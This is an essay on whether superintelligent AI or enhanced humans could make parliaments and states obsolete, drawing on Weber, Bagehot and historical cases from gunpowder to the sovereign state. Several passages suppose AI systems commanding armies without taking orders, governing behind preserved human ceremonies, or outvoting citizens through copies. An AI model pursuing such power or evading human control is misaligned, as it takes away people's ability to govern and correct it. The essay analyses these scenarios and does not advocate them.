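# Would superintelligent AI or enhanced humans make human political institutions obsolete?

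## What it would mean for political institutions to become obsolete

Human societies make binding decisions through institutions that people run, such as parliaments, courts, ministries and town councils. Writers on artificial intelligence and human enhancement ask whether those institutions could survive the arrival of AI systems or technologically altered people far more capable than the people now in charge. Gunpowder and the printing press raised similar worries by unsettling rulers, and by late 2026 the worry about AI had grown into a public dispute over whether to deliberately hand it governing authority. In that dispute, "obsolete" can mean several things, including that parliaments disappear or that they keep meeting with nothing left to decide.

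A political institution is a lasting set of offices and rules through which a society makes and enforces binding collective decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* describes such an institution as a structure of roles occupied by human persons, each role with its own tasks and rules. The roles usually outlive their holders. The entry also distinguishes what an institution consists of from what keeps it in existence. Judges make up the US Supreme Court, for example, but it lasts because American citizens accept its authority. The phrase "human persons" should not settle the present question, because a parliament with machines in its seats would then stop being an institution merely by definition.

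Most other political institutions depend on the state. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its means rather than by its tasks, because states have at one time or another taken on almost every task. He called a state a human community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Anyone else may use force only as far as the state allows. So if an AI system commanded a country's police and army and took no orders, the ministers might keep their offices and salaries, but they would no longer be running a state in Weber's sense.

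A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. A transhuman, or enhanced human, is a person with mental or physical capacities that technology has raised well beyond the present human range.

### Four outcomes

An institution is obsolete once someone or something else effectively makes the decisions it exists to make, even if it still formally exists. For example, a parliament that sets its country's taxes each year would be obsolete in that role if an AI system became far better at the job than any member or Treasury official and effectively made the decisions instead.

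The country might abolish the parliament, in which case its offices lapse and the system sets taxes under its own name. If the parliament is hollowed out instead, its members still debate and vote, but they pass whatever budget the system drafts because none of them could improve it or enforce a refusal. Under conversion, the parliament survives by taking up new purposes or admitting new holders of power. It might give up taxation and hear complaints against the system, or AI systems might take the seats. The remaining possibility is continued rule, in which the parliament uses the system much as it now uses clerks and economists, often following the advice but rejecting it when members choose.

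Abolition and hollowing out both make the parliament obsolete. Conversion is harder to classify, because a human political institution can lose either its function or its human members and keep the other. A parliament that handles complaints instead of taxation has lost its old function but still has human members. If machines fill the seats and do the same work, the institution survives but humans no longer govern.

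An observer cannot distinguish hollowing out from continued rule by counting approvals, because in both cases members approve nearly everything the system proposes. The two cases differ in what would happen if members refused, and nobody may know what would happen if there has been no refusal for a long time.

### Prediction and evaluation

Whether human political institutions will become obsolete is a separate question from whether they should, and the word "legitimacy" is used in discussing both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the word's descriptive sense refers to what people believe about a ruler's authority, while its normative sense refers to whether that authority meets some standard of justification. Many philosophers accordingly distinguish an effective authority, which claims the right to rule and meets with enough acquiescence,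 from a legitimate one, which has that right. An AI system could become an effective authority over a country without having the right to rule it, and a human parliament could keep that right after losing the ability to rule. A forecast that AI systems will govern therefore doesn't show that they would have the right to, nor would proving that only humans have that right prevent AI systems from governing.

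The two questions are connected in one way, because people's beliefs about who has the right to rule affect how they behave. According to the encyclopedia, Weber held that faith in a social order makes conduct more stable than self-interest or habit does. A forecaster therefore has to account for what people think of machine rule, including opinions the forecaster considers mistaken.

### What a ruling institution needs

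A governing body needs enough knowledge to make good enough decisions, the power to have them carried out, and legitimacy in the descriptive sense, meaning that people accept its right to decide. Whether its decisions are good enough depends partly on the alternatives. A finance ministry that performs acceptably today might look negligent compared with a rival that rarely got a forecast wrong.

Weber's main point about power was that no ruler rules alone. Organised rule requires an obedient staff and the material means of administration and force, such as money, buildings, weapons and vehicles. In a modern state, officials own none of these things personally. Pay and social honour bind them to the ruler, and Weber thought the fear of losing both was ultimately what kept them loyal. He also listed three grounds on which people accept rule as legitimate: tradition, devotion to a leader's extraordinary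 personal gifts (charisma), and belief in the validity of legal rules. He recognised that people also obey out of fear and hope.

Each requirement supports a different argument that human institutions will become obsolete, and the arguments have different weak points.

The argument from knowledge is that machines will make better decisions than humans, so leaving decisions with humans will waste money and lives, and the decisions will pass to machines. But better judgment alone only justifies using machines as advisers. Rulers have always employed people who knew more than they did, and a finance minister does not lose office to the department's best economist. The argument must also show why human rulers could not keep the final say. Perhaps every government that overrules the machines will fall behind its competitors, or perhaps ministers will no longer understand the advice well enough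 to judge it.

The argument from power doesn't depend on whether machines would govern well or whether anyone would approve, because neither would change the outcome if nobody could resist them. Weber's analysis suggests why AI would be unusual in this respect. Rulers have so far depended on human staff, who could refuse orders, and machines that did the policing and the accounts would weaken or end that dependence. But the person giving the orders might still be human. For example, a president with an obedient machine army could make parliament obsolete.

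Another argument, from legitimacy, is that people will come to prefer machines and willingly give up their own institutions. Two of Weber's three grounds for legitimacy could support this preference. A statute could delegate decisions to an AI system, which would give it legal standing, and popular awe at its abilities might work like charisma. The third ground, tradition, would not be available to a new system, at least at first. The difficulty is that people can change their minds, and a system that ruled only because they liked it would lose office when they stopped, unless power had moved to it in the meantime.

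Evidence for one of these arguments does little to support the others. For example, a survey showing that voters trust algorithms more than politicians is not evidence that algorithms make better policy, let alone that voters could not switch them off.

### The British Crown

The British monarchy shows that an institution can meet one requirement for obsolescence without meeting another, because the office still exists after losing most of its power. A bill passed by both Houses of Parliament still needs royal assent to become law. According to the Institute for Government's *The monarch, royal family and parliament*, this assent is a formality, and no monarch has withheld it since 1708.

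Even the last royal veto was hardly a case of a monarch defying a government. The journal of the House of Lords records that on 11 March 1708 Queen Anne assented to eleven bills and refused one, for settling the militia of Scotland. The clerk announced the refusal with the customary formula, "La Raine se avisera", the Queen will consider it. Anne then told the two Houses that a French fleet had left Dunkirk with the Pretender, the exiled Stuart claimant to her throne, on board. Her ministers had advised her to refuse the bill because they feared that a Scottish militia might prove disloyal.

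An institution can stop using a formal power long before it loses real power, as the British monarchy did with its veto. Torrance (2023) recounts in *The royal prerogative and ministerial advice* that George I stopped attending his cabinet after he came to the throne in 1714, and a prime minister emerged in his place. Yet two generations later George III was still choosing ministers and pressing a war in America that his own chief minister disliked. He didn't need a veto as long as he could get his way earlier, through the men he appointed and the parliamentary votes that royal patronage secured. Torrance dates the last time a monarch dismissed a government to 1834, though some historians say 1783.

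Power finally shifted from the British monarch to ministers because governments needed a majority in the House of Commons. A king could reject his ministers' advice only if he could find other ministers with a majority there, and after the Reform Acts of 1832 a majority depended increasingly on voters and less on royal favour. When George V considered withholding assent from a bill for Irish Home Rule, the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, wrote to him that ministers would give his objections serious consideration but that "the ultimate decision rests with them". The king still had the legal power to refuse, but he gave his assent.

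Walter Bagehot's *The English Constitution* (1867) supplied the vocabulary for this condition. Bagehot, an English journalist, thought that the textbooks of his day described a constitution that no longer existed. His opening chapter, *The Cabinet*, divided old constitutions into "dignified" parts, which inspire the population's reverence, and "efficient" parts, which do the governing. The Queen headed the dignified part and the Prime Minister the efficient part. Bagehot thought the dignified part was useful because a constitution has to win authority before it can use any, and the old ceremonial offices win it. In terms of the three requirements, the Cabinet had the knowledge and the power, and it borrowed much of its legitimacy from the Crown.

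Hollowing out can last because the new rulers have a reason to keep the old office going. Bagehot wrote that royalty "acts as a disguise", letting the real rulers change without inattentive people noticing. He also doubted that anyone could create a substitute, and mocked a French scheme for a new ceremonial "grand elector" because a new office inherits no reverence. If he was right, people who governed through machines, or machines that governed for themselves, would do better to preserve an ancient parliament than to design a new one. The survival of familiar ceremonies would then be poor evidence that humans were still in charge.

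Bagehot thought the reverence existed because most of the English could not understand a constitution and were unfit for elective government. A reader can reject that explanation and still accept his distinction.

The Crown also retains some influence. Bagehot said the monarch had the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn, and he thought a shrewd king with decades of experience could use these rights to influence ministers considerably. In 1945, by Torrance's account, George VI persuaded Clement Attlee to make Ernest Bevin foreign secretary instead of Hugh Dalton. The monarch may even retain a limited veto. Blackburn (2023), in *The Formal Powers of the Royal Head of State*, treats royal assent as automatic on the prime minister's advice unless the prime minister has lost the political authority to govern. The constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey, whom Torrance cites, thinks the monarch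 may have a narrow discretion to refuse assent to protect fundamental principles such as representative government, but never because of disagreement with a policy. No British monarch has tested either view, so we can only guess whether the Crown would work as an emergency check.

The same history includes the other outcomes. England abolished its monarchy after executing Charles I in 1649 and restored it in 1660. The royal prerogative, the body of legal powers that need no authority from Parliament, was converted. Ministers now make treaties and conduct foreign affairs with powers that once belonged to the monarch personally. Parliament continued to rule. Whether the Crown became obsolete therefore depends on whether "the Crown" means the monarch or the powers attached to the office.

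### Why enhanced humans and AI are different problems

The Crown lost its power to other people. Cabinet ministers live under the laws they propose, and voters can remove them. Enhanced humans would resemble those ministers more closely than AI systems would, because an enhanced person would be born a citizen of some country, with one vote and a right to stand for office. A parliament of enhanced people would still be a parliament of citizens, but everyone else might be their equal only in law.

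One difference between AI and enhanced humans is speed. If an AI system can draft and revise in minutes what a committee covers in a month, legislators must either delay everything or approve what they have not read. Enhanced people might think faster than their colleagues, but the gap is likely to be smaller as long as they think with biological brains.

Unlike people, AI systems can also be copied, so ten can become ten thousand as soon as someone supplies the hardware. The same increase in enhanced humans would take years of births or medical treatment. Copies of a single AI system could fill every post in a ministry, leaving no colleague with a different mind to object.

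Last, AI systems do not vote in any country's elections, so if they governed, people would be ruled by outsiders to their political community, somewhat like a colony under a governor it did not choose and who does not share its fate. Making AI systems citizens would meet that objection, but if each citizen had one vote, whoever could run the most copies would have the most votes.

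## Technologies that displaced ruling institutions, 1450 to 1945

New technology has helped to bring down rulers before, but other people always replaced them. Between the first effective siege cannon and the Second World War, it helped to end or remake independent cities, the Catholic Church's authority in much of northern Europe, the Aztec and Inca empires, and parliaments elected only by men who owned property. Historians still disagree about how much technology contributed to these changes.

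### Gunpowder and the cost of war

A medieval lord with a strong castle could defy a king, because besiegers might need months to starve him out. By about 1450, heavy cannon could break high stone walls much faster. Engineers, first in Italy, responded with low, thick ramparts and angled bastions, from which defenders could fire along every stretch of wall. These fortresses were very expensive to build, and taking one required a large army and a long siege.

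These costs were largely fixed. A duchy paid about as much as a kingdom for a train of siege guns, but the kingdom could spread the cost over many more taxpayers. The republic of Siena began building ambitious new fortifications in the 1550s, which left it too little money to raise a relieving army, and it surrendered to Spanish and Florentine forces in 1555.

The American sociologist Charles Tilly developed the best-known theory of how war changed government. In his account, as summarised in *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023), medieval kings left much of their defence to half-independent vassals, who in return could draw revenue from the local population. As wars became more expensive, kings had to bypass the vassals and tax people directly. States that won territory gained resources for the next war, while the losers shrank or vanished.

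Tilly's counts suggest how many rulers lost their independence. He estimated in 1975 that Europe had 500 independent political units in 1500 and twenty-something in 1900, according to the Theopolis Institute's *State-formation* (2011). The earlier figure depends heavily on what counts as a state. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018) gives a range of 80 to 500 for 1490, compared with about 30 for 1890.

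Historians have long disputed whether gunpowder caused this consolidation, as part of a debate over the "military revolution", a term Michael Roberts introduced in a 1955 lecture. Roberts argued that new infantry tactics between 1560 and 1660 led to bigger armies and so to stronger states. Geoffrey Parker later put more weight on the new fortresses. Jeremy Black objected that much of the growth came after 1660, when governments had already become stronger, so strong states may have produced the big armies. Historians agree that armies grew. Henri IV of France assembled no more than 55,000 troops for a planned campaign in 1610, but Louis XIV had 362,000 in the Nine Years' War at the end of the century, according to *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012).

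Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, most directly challenges Tilly's view that large states had the advantage. Using data on every European state from 1100 to 1790, Abramson found that the typical state stayed small throughout the supposed revolution and that small states were more likely to survive than large ones. Abramson argues that this was because rich cities could buy guns and hire soldiers. Venice in the fifteenth century had 60 percent more revenue than France. On this account, small states flourished where trade and towns were strong, and large territorial states formed where towns were weak.

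Cederman and colleagues reanalysed Abramson's border data and reached a different conclusion, mainly because they gave large states more weight. The number of states fell only from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790, but a simple count gives a tiny abbey the same weight as France. They calculated the chance that two randomly chosen points in Europe lay in the same state, which rose from 0.09 to 0.23. They then matched border changes to 346 wars between states and found that large states expanded faster in wartime. Prussia grew mostly by war, although France gained slightly more land peacefully than by war. They found only weak evidence that defeats set off a spiral of further losses.

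Both findings can be true, since a few great powers could grow while many small states survived around them. But they give gunpowder a smaller role than the simple story does. Cederman and colleagues tested the effect of war, not of cannon. Most of the fall in the number of states also came after 1790, more than three centuries after cannon began breaking walls. Napoleon eliminated most of the small German states, and nationalists later unified Germany and Italy.

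The pressure of war also did not always produce a state that could pay for it. Karaman and Pamuk (2013) found that this pressure raised tax revenue more under representative governments in commercial, urban economies, and more under authoritarian governments in agrarian ones. Poland-Lithuania was one of the largest states in Europe, but its nobles kept the crown short of money and soldiers, and its neighbours had divided up all of its territory by 1795.

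### Printing and the Church

The medieval Church had governing powers. It ran courts and collected tithes, and some bishops in Germany ruled whole territories. Johann Gutenberg's press, which he developed in Mainz around 1450, gave the Church's critics a cheap way to reach people whom the Church had previously been able to shield from their ideas. Martin Luther's 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Reformers also issued pamphlets of about eight pages, which literate people read aloud to those who couldn't read. Transport was expensive and there was no copyright, so these works spread mainly through reprints made in other towns.

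A city that accepted the Reformation usually ended the clergy's old privileges and seized or destroyed the Church's wealth. But printing did not inherently favour reformers, since the Church was one of the printers' biggest early customers and used them to produce indulgences, papal decrees and propaganda for a crusade.

In *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2011) measured the effect of printing by comparing cities in Central and Western Europe that had a press by 1500 with cities that did not, and recording whether each was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. A raw comparison is misleading because printers went to large cities, universities and the seats of bishops, where the Church was often strong. After adjusting for these and other differences, including distance from the reformers' bases in Wittenberg and Zürich, Rubin found that cities with a press were 9.4 percentage points more likely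 to be Protestant in 1560 and 11.0 points more likely in 1600. Rubin found no reliable difference in 1530.

These adjustments could not account for everything. For example, Rubin had no measure of how many people in each city could read before printing arrived, and literacy might have affected both the demand for books and the response to Luther. He therefore used distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that affected whether a city had a press but should not otherwise have affected its religion. The first printers were Gutenberg's assistants and partners, who guarded the secret of casting metal type, so presses spread outward from Mainz. Rubin estimated how much distance from Mainz changed a city's chance of having a press, then used only the variation in presses that distance predicted to estimate the effect on religion. With this method, he estimated that a press raised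 the chance that a city was Protestant by 52.1 percentage points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. The version he published in 2014 puts the effect by 1600 at 29 points or more.

The method assumes that distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing, which nobody can prove. Rubin showed that distance did not predict whether a city had a bishop or was a self-governing imperial city. But his two estimates for 1560 differ more than fourfold, and an alternative calculation in his appendix found a negative, though statistically insignificant, effect for 1600. The evidence that printing helped the early Reformation is better than the evidence for any particular estimate of how much it helped.

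Rubin's study also cannot show that the Reformation would have failed without printing, since all its cities were in a Europe that already had presses. It cannot separate the effect of Luther's pamphlets from print's possible role in strengthening townspeople who already resented the clergy, either. Cologne was a leading centre of printing and stayed Catholic. Most of the study's variation in religion comes from the Holy Roman Empire, where city councils and princes often decided whether to let the reformers in. In England the king broke with Rome largely for political reasons. Rubin thinks that politics mattered more to the survival of Protestantism than to its first spread. The press weakened people's belief in the Church's right to rule, but it was usually governments with soldiers and an interest in Church property that removed the Church from power.

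### Conquest by better-armed outsiders

Kings and reformers fought opponents who had much the same tools. European conquest overseas is the closest historical case of rulers losing power to a much more capable group, although the Europeans' advantage was in weapons, ships and organisation, not intelligence.

In the Americas, Spanish invaders destroyed the Aztec and Inca governments. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few cannon, and two years later he held the ruins of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in Peru, and killed thousands of his followers without losing a man. Steel and horses gave small groups of Spaniards an enormous advantage in open combat, and capturing a ruler could paralyse a government that took its orders from him.

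The usual objection is that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and local allies. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men. He returned with tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other peoples who hated Aztec rule, and by then smallpox had killed the new Aztec emperor, Cuitláhuac, and a large part of the city's population. Pizarro arrived just as Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his half-brother, and peoples whom the Incas had conquered soon joined the Spanish. It is therefore hard to know what steel and gunpowder would have achieved alone. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no emperor to capture and learned to fight on horseback, kept most of their land for as long as Spain ruled Chile.

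Even in Mexico and Peru, where the imperial offices disappeared, Spain converted the lower offices to its own use. It needed people who could collect tribute and organise labour, so it kept many local lords in place and set up town councils under native nobles.

The British in India more often left the ruler in place. From the late eighteenth century the East India Company, a trading company with its own army, offered Indian princes what it called subsidiary alliances. The prince accepted Company troops and paid for them in cash or land. He also gave up his independent foreign policy and received a British official, the resident, at his court. Hyderabad, one of the largest states, accepted such an alliance in 1798. A prince who paid the Company to defend him had less money for his own army, so the arrangement became harder to leave the longer it lasted.

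A resident's advice could be hard to refuse. The British claimed a say in successions and the choice of ministers, and in 1875 they deposed the ruler of Baroda for misgovernment. The Company had annexed some states, including Awadh in 1856, but after the rebellion of 1857 the British Crown took over and promised to respect the Company's treaties with the princes. More than 500 princely states still existed in 1947, covering about two-fifths of India's territory. Their rulers had kept their palaces, titles and gun salutes for generations after losing the power to make war or peace.

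This hollowing out affected some functions more than others. The British took over almost all defence and diplomacy, while many princes still ran schools, courts and taxation. Baroda introduced compulsory primary education in 1906, well before British India did. A weaker ruler may therefore keep real authority over matters the stronger power does not care about, but only while that power remains indifferent or believes direct rule would cost more.

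The Indian case is weaker evidence for the power of technology than it first appears. By 1800 the armies of Mysore and the Marathas, two of the Company's main opponents, had modern artillery and infantry trained in European methods. The Company's greater advantage was money, above all the taxes of Bengal, which let it pay its troops regularly and borrow from Indian bankers. Most of those troops were Indian. When much of the Bengal army mutinied in 1857, the British lost control of large parts of northern India and needed more than a year to recover it. They still depended on the obedience of the people they ruled, as Weber thought all rulers did.

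### Railways, mass armies and the vote

In nineteenth-century Europe, technology changed institutions from within by making ordinary men more useful to the state. Before the railway, armies had to find most of their food where they marched, so a force of millions would soon have starved. Trains could supply such a force, and the telegraph let generals command it.

To test whether this explains the mass army, Onorato and colleagues collected figures on army size, the share of the population under arms and recruitment methods for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Their main analysis covers 443 cases, each a great power at war in a given year. They tested for breaks at 1789, when the French Revolution began, and at 1859, when France first used railways extensively in a war. They found no general increase after 1789. After 1859, wartime armies were about two million men larger on average,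 and the share of the population under arms was about two percentage points higher, more than double the eighteenth-century average of 1.6 percent.

The length of a country's railways accounted for most of the second break. Each additional thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, income, literacy and democracy. Literacy, used as a stand-in for nationalism, mattered mainly in countries with many railways. France's revolutionary army of 1794 was about twice the size of its largest army earlier in the century, but the French army of 1918 was 6.6 times the size of Napoleon's in 1812.

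Onorato and colleagues address the objection that governments planning large wars might have built railways for that purpose. They cite earlier research showing that states under military threat tended to take control of their railways but, with a few exceptions, did not build more track. They also compare the British army with the navy, which railways could not move. Between 1813 and 1917 the number of sailors grew by a little over 150 percent and the number of soldiers by 1,231 percent. This comparison is suggestive but not decisive, since the trench warfare of 1917 would have needed huge armies for other reasons too.

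Railways were also associated with universal conscription, meaning compulsory service that the rich could not escape by paying for a substitute, but not with conscription in general, which several states had used long before. A government that wanted millions of soldiers could no longer rely on the poor alone, and many of the men it asked to risk their lives had no vote. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, argue that elites gave such men political rights because conscripts fight well only if they have something to gain.

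The evidence supports a narrow version of this claim. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) examined countries that had not yet given all men the vote, and counted 47 extensions of the vote in 1,371 country-years. Without conscription, the estimated chance of an extension in a given year was about 1.5 percent in both war and peace. With conscription, it was 2.3 percent in peacetime and 11.9 percent in wartime. Conscription did not make extensions to women alone more likely, as one would expect if the vote was a concession to men who had to fight.

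British history fits this finding well. Britain first introduced general conscription in 1916, and in 1918 Parliament abolished the property requirement for male voters. It also gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property test, largely in recognition of their part in the war effort. Germany fits less well. Ingesson and colleagues cite Bismarck's giving the vote to men over 25 in the new empire in 1871, after the war with France. But he had already done so in the North German Confederation in 1867, and the parliament these men elected could not dismiss the chancellor.

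More broadly, Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and transitions to democracy as a whole, which also require competitive elections and a government that answers to voters or their representatives. Fear of revolution may explain more of the change. Aidt and Jensen (2014) found that European countries between 1820 and 1938 extended the vote when upheaval in neighbouring states made revolution at home look more likely, although they also found some evidence that war prompted reform. Soldiers could be part of that threat. Troops in Petrograd joined the crowds in 1917, sailors at Kiel began the German revolution in 1918, and the ruling dynasties of Russia and Germany fell.

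Neither Onorato's team nor Ingesson's tested the whole chain from railways to votes. The most defensible reading is that railways made mass armies possible, and that governments that relied on conscripts were then more willing to share power with them. Parliaments survived this change by keeping their chambers and procedures while their electorates grew from a propertied minority to most of the adult population.

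### How the old rulers lost their place

In most of these cases, rulers fell or had to share power because technology changed who was needed to fight and pay taxes, or because it helped an outside power overwhelm them. Expensive guns made a vassal's castle less useful to a king than a reliable tax, and railways made it worthwhile to arm farm labourers and factory workers by the million. The Aztec and Inca emperors fell to outsiders, who were helped by epidemics and by the emperors' own discontented subjects. No new invention at home had deprived these emperors of soldiers or tribute.

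Printing fits this pattern least well, because it changed what people believed before it changed which people rulers needed. Cologne and Nuremberg both had busy presses, but the Church kept its property in Cologne and lost it in Nuremberg. The outcome depended partly on whether the local authorities wanted to take the Church's place.

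## Why other institutions outlasted the technology they were built for

Some institutions survived the technologies that brought down others. The papacy still governs the Catholic Church more than five centuries after Gutenberg introduced his printing press, the British Parliament continued to legislate as the country industrialised, and the world has far more sovereign states than it had when the first atomic bomb exploded. One explanation is that an institution becomes hard to replace once people have organised their lives around it. Another is that these institutions changed so much that only parts of them survived.

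### Why replacing an institution is costly

Social scientists call a process path dependent when early steps make it increasingly hard to change course. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates the idea with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance that the next is red rises from one half to two thirds. After a thousand draws, one more ball barely changes the mix. The final mix could be almost anything, and it depends mostly on the first few draws.

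The economist Brian Arthur identified four conditions that make technologies behave like this, and the economic historian Douglass North argued that institutions meet all of them. A commercial court, for example, is expensive to found, but its founders pay that cost only once. Lawyers and merchants learn its procedures, so they use it better than they would use a new one. A merchant also gains more from the court if other merchants accept its judgments. Finally, people prefer to back an arrangement that will last, so the court is more likely to survive if they expect it to.

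Pierson thinks it is misleading to call these investments sunk costs. Economists use that term for money that nobody can recover and that should therefore not affect the next decision. A lawyer's knowledge of the existing law still earns an income, so the lawyer has a sound reason to oppose a new legal code. North added that each institution encourages people to build others that fit it. Reformers who replace one may therefore have to adjust many more.

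Power also creates path dependence. People who control an institution can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour, which turns a small advantage into a large one. Pierson points out that the resulting inequality may be hard to see, because opponents who expect to lose stop fighting openly.

Pierson argues that bad choices are corrected much more weakly in politics than in markets, replying to some economists' objection that investors can profit by backing a better option. A badly run firm loses its customers, but few rival governments are ready to take over a badly run country's citizens. Voters also find it hard to tell which policy caused which result, and many constitutions are designed to make change difficult. Pierson makes an exception for elections and international relations, where competition can be fierce.

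### Four kinds of gradual change

Path dependence explains why institutions last better than it explains how they change in the meantime. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, argue that no institution keeps going by itself. Its rules give some people more money and power than others, so the winners must keep gathering support while the losers look for openings. The two political scientists distinguish four kinds of change:

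- **Displacement:** new rules replace old ones. This can happen suddenly in a revolution, or slowly, as when markets in China and Cuba drew people away from state-run arrangements.
- **Layering:** reformers add new rules to the old ones. European conservatives who could not abolish public pensions added voluntary private pensions beside them, hoping that these would eventually matter more.
- **Drift:** the rules stay the same, but their effects change because circumstances do. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party held on to power partly by leaving parliamentary seats in the countryside as voters moved to the cities.
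- **Conversion:** people put existing rules to a new use. New leaders gradually turned the YMCA from a mainly religious body into a community organisation.

Which kind of change occurs depends on whether defenders of the old rules can block it and on how much freedom officials have in interpreting those rules. Defenders with strong vetoes can usually stop displacement and conversion. Layering is harder for them to stop because it leaves the old rules in place, and drift happens if they fail to act.

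Displacement can abolish an institution, while drift can leave it in place with little influence, as Mahoney and Thelen think happened to monarchies. AI could cause drift without anyone amending a law. For example, judges might keep their full power to review government decisions, but that power would matter much less if software made millions of those decisions a day.

### The papacy and the British Parliament

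During the sixteenth century, governments in much of northern Europe displaced the pope's authority. Elsewhere, Rome added new controls to the old Church, and printing helped to apply them. Paul IV issued an index of forbidden books in 1559, and in 1570 Pius V prescribed a standard missal, the book of texts for the Mass, for most of the Western Church. Scribes copying by hand could hardly have produced a uniform text on that scale. Printing had spread Luther's pamphlets, but it also strengthened Rome's control over the clergy who remained.

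The pope's political power lasted less well. He ruled much of central Italy until the nineteenth century, but Italian troops took Rome, his last possession, in September 1870. Two months earlier, a council of bishops had declared him infallible when he formally defines doctrine on faith or morals. The Church's 1917 legal code then gave him the right to appoint bishops. Catholic kings had previously chosen many of them. The papacy, once part church and part principality, survived as the headquarters of a worldwide religion, but the pope now governs less than half a square kilometre.

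Parliament is a better example of a political institution that survived, because it kept its main function. By 1830 the distribution of seats in the House of Commons no longer matched the population. Old Sarum, a hill with hardly any inhabitants, had two members, while Manchester, with more than 100,000 people, had none of its own. The Reform Act of 1832 took away all the seats of 56 small boroughs and gave two to Manchester. In 1846 a Parliament still full of landowners repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs that protected the price of their grain.

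The House of Lords changed mainly through layering. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish this chamber of hereditary aristocrats and later had several chances to do so. Instead, as Mahoney and Thelen recount, a Liberal government limited the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one introduced life peers in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary peers around the end of the century. By 2006 the Lords had become a significant defender of civil liberties.

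The first Reform Act came sixty years after Richard Arkwright's first water-powered cotton mill, built in 1771, and the reform of the Lords took most of another century. Parliament's success in adapting to industry is therefore weak evidence that it could adapt to a technology that changed the economy in five years.

### The sovereign state after 1945

The sovereign state has lasted as a type of institution, but individual states used to disappear often. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, says "state death" occurs when a state formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared about once every three years, although the world had about a third as many states as it has now. Around a quarter of all states in that period died violently at some point. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back.

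Violent state deaths virtually ceased after 1945, according to the statistical analysis in Fazal (2004), *State Death in the International System*. States between two rivals were much more likely to die than others, but a state's power was only loosely related to its survival. Exceptions since 1945 include South Vietnam, which North Vietnam absorbed in 1975, and Kuwait, which Iraq seized in 1990 before an American-led coalition drove Iraq out. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although the United States annexed neither country.

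Fazal attributes the decline mainly to a shared norm that states should not take one another's territory by force. The United States promoted it, the United Nations Charter codified it, and newly independent states wrote similar commitments into the founding documents of their regional organisations. Some leaders follow it because they have no territorial ambitions, and others because they fear punishment or a wider war. Nuclear weapons and growing trade also made conquest less attractive. Writing soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Fazal warned that the norm could lapse if other countries did not enforce it.

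Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, doubts that the norm had so much effect. Using new data on attempted conquests, Altman found that states now rarely try to take over whole countries but still often seize small parts of them, especially thinly populated areas without a garrison. This suggests that they are avoiding war rather than respecting borders. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) also found that, in the developing world, state death became less likely after 1945 only for "territorial contenders", which hold territory without recognition as sovereign states. A norm that governs relations between sovereign states should have protected the recognised ones.

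The disagreement affects what to expect from AI. If fear of war protects states, a technology that made conquest quick and safe could bring back the old rate of state death. If the norm protects them, their survival would depend on whether other powers were willing and able to punish a conqueror. In both cases, states survive partly because of outside conditions that could change.

A state can also have secure borders without governing well, or at all. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who argues that fixed borders let the rulers of weak states neglect their defence. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to keep his country's borders.

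### Measuring persistence in Peru

Economists have studied more systematically whether places that had different institutions centuries ago still differ. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) examines a forced-labour system that Spain imposed in 1573. The mita required more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica. Communities just outside the mita's boundary were exempt.

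Dell compared districts on either side of that boundary, a method called regression discontinuity. If geography and earlier history change smoothly across the line, a sudden jump in living standards there is probably an effect of the mita. In simplified form, the calculation was:

living standard = constant + γ × mita + smooth effect of location + other controls + error

Here "mita" is 1 for districts inside the boundary and 0 for those outside, so γ (gamma) measures the jump. Much of the boundary follows a steep mountain edge, where altitude changes abruptly. Dell therefore used only a stretch in southern Peru where altitude and ethnicity were similar on both sides. Spanish tax assessments from 1572 were also similar there, which suggests the districts were about equally prosperous before the mita began. Dell left out the city of Cusco, the former Inca capital, because its wealth might have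 had causes older than the mita.

Dell estimated that the mita lowered household consumption in 2001 by around 25 percent and raised the share of schoolchildren with stunted growth in 2005 by around 6 percentage points. Dell modelled the effect of location in three ways, using distance to Potosí, distance to the boundary, or longitude and latitude together. For the 1,478 households within 100 kilometres of the boundary, all three gave a consumption loss of 24 to 29 percent. But the estimate using longitude and latitude, the most flexible version, was too imprecise to rule out no effect on consumption. In that version, the rise in stunting was 7 to 11 points and was statistically significant at the 5 percent level only among districts touching the boundary.

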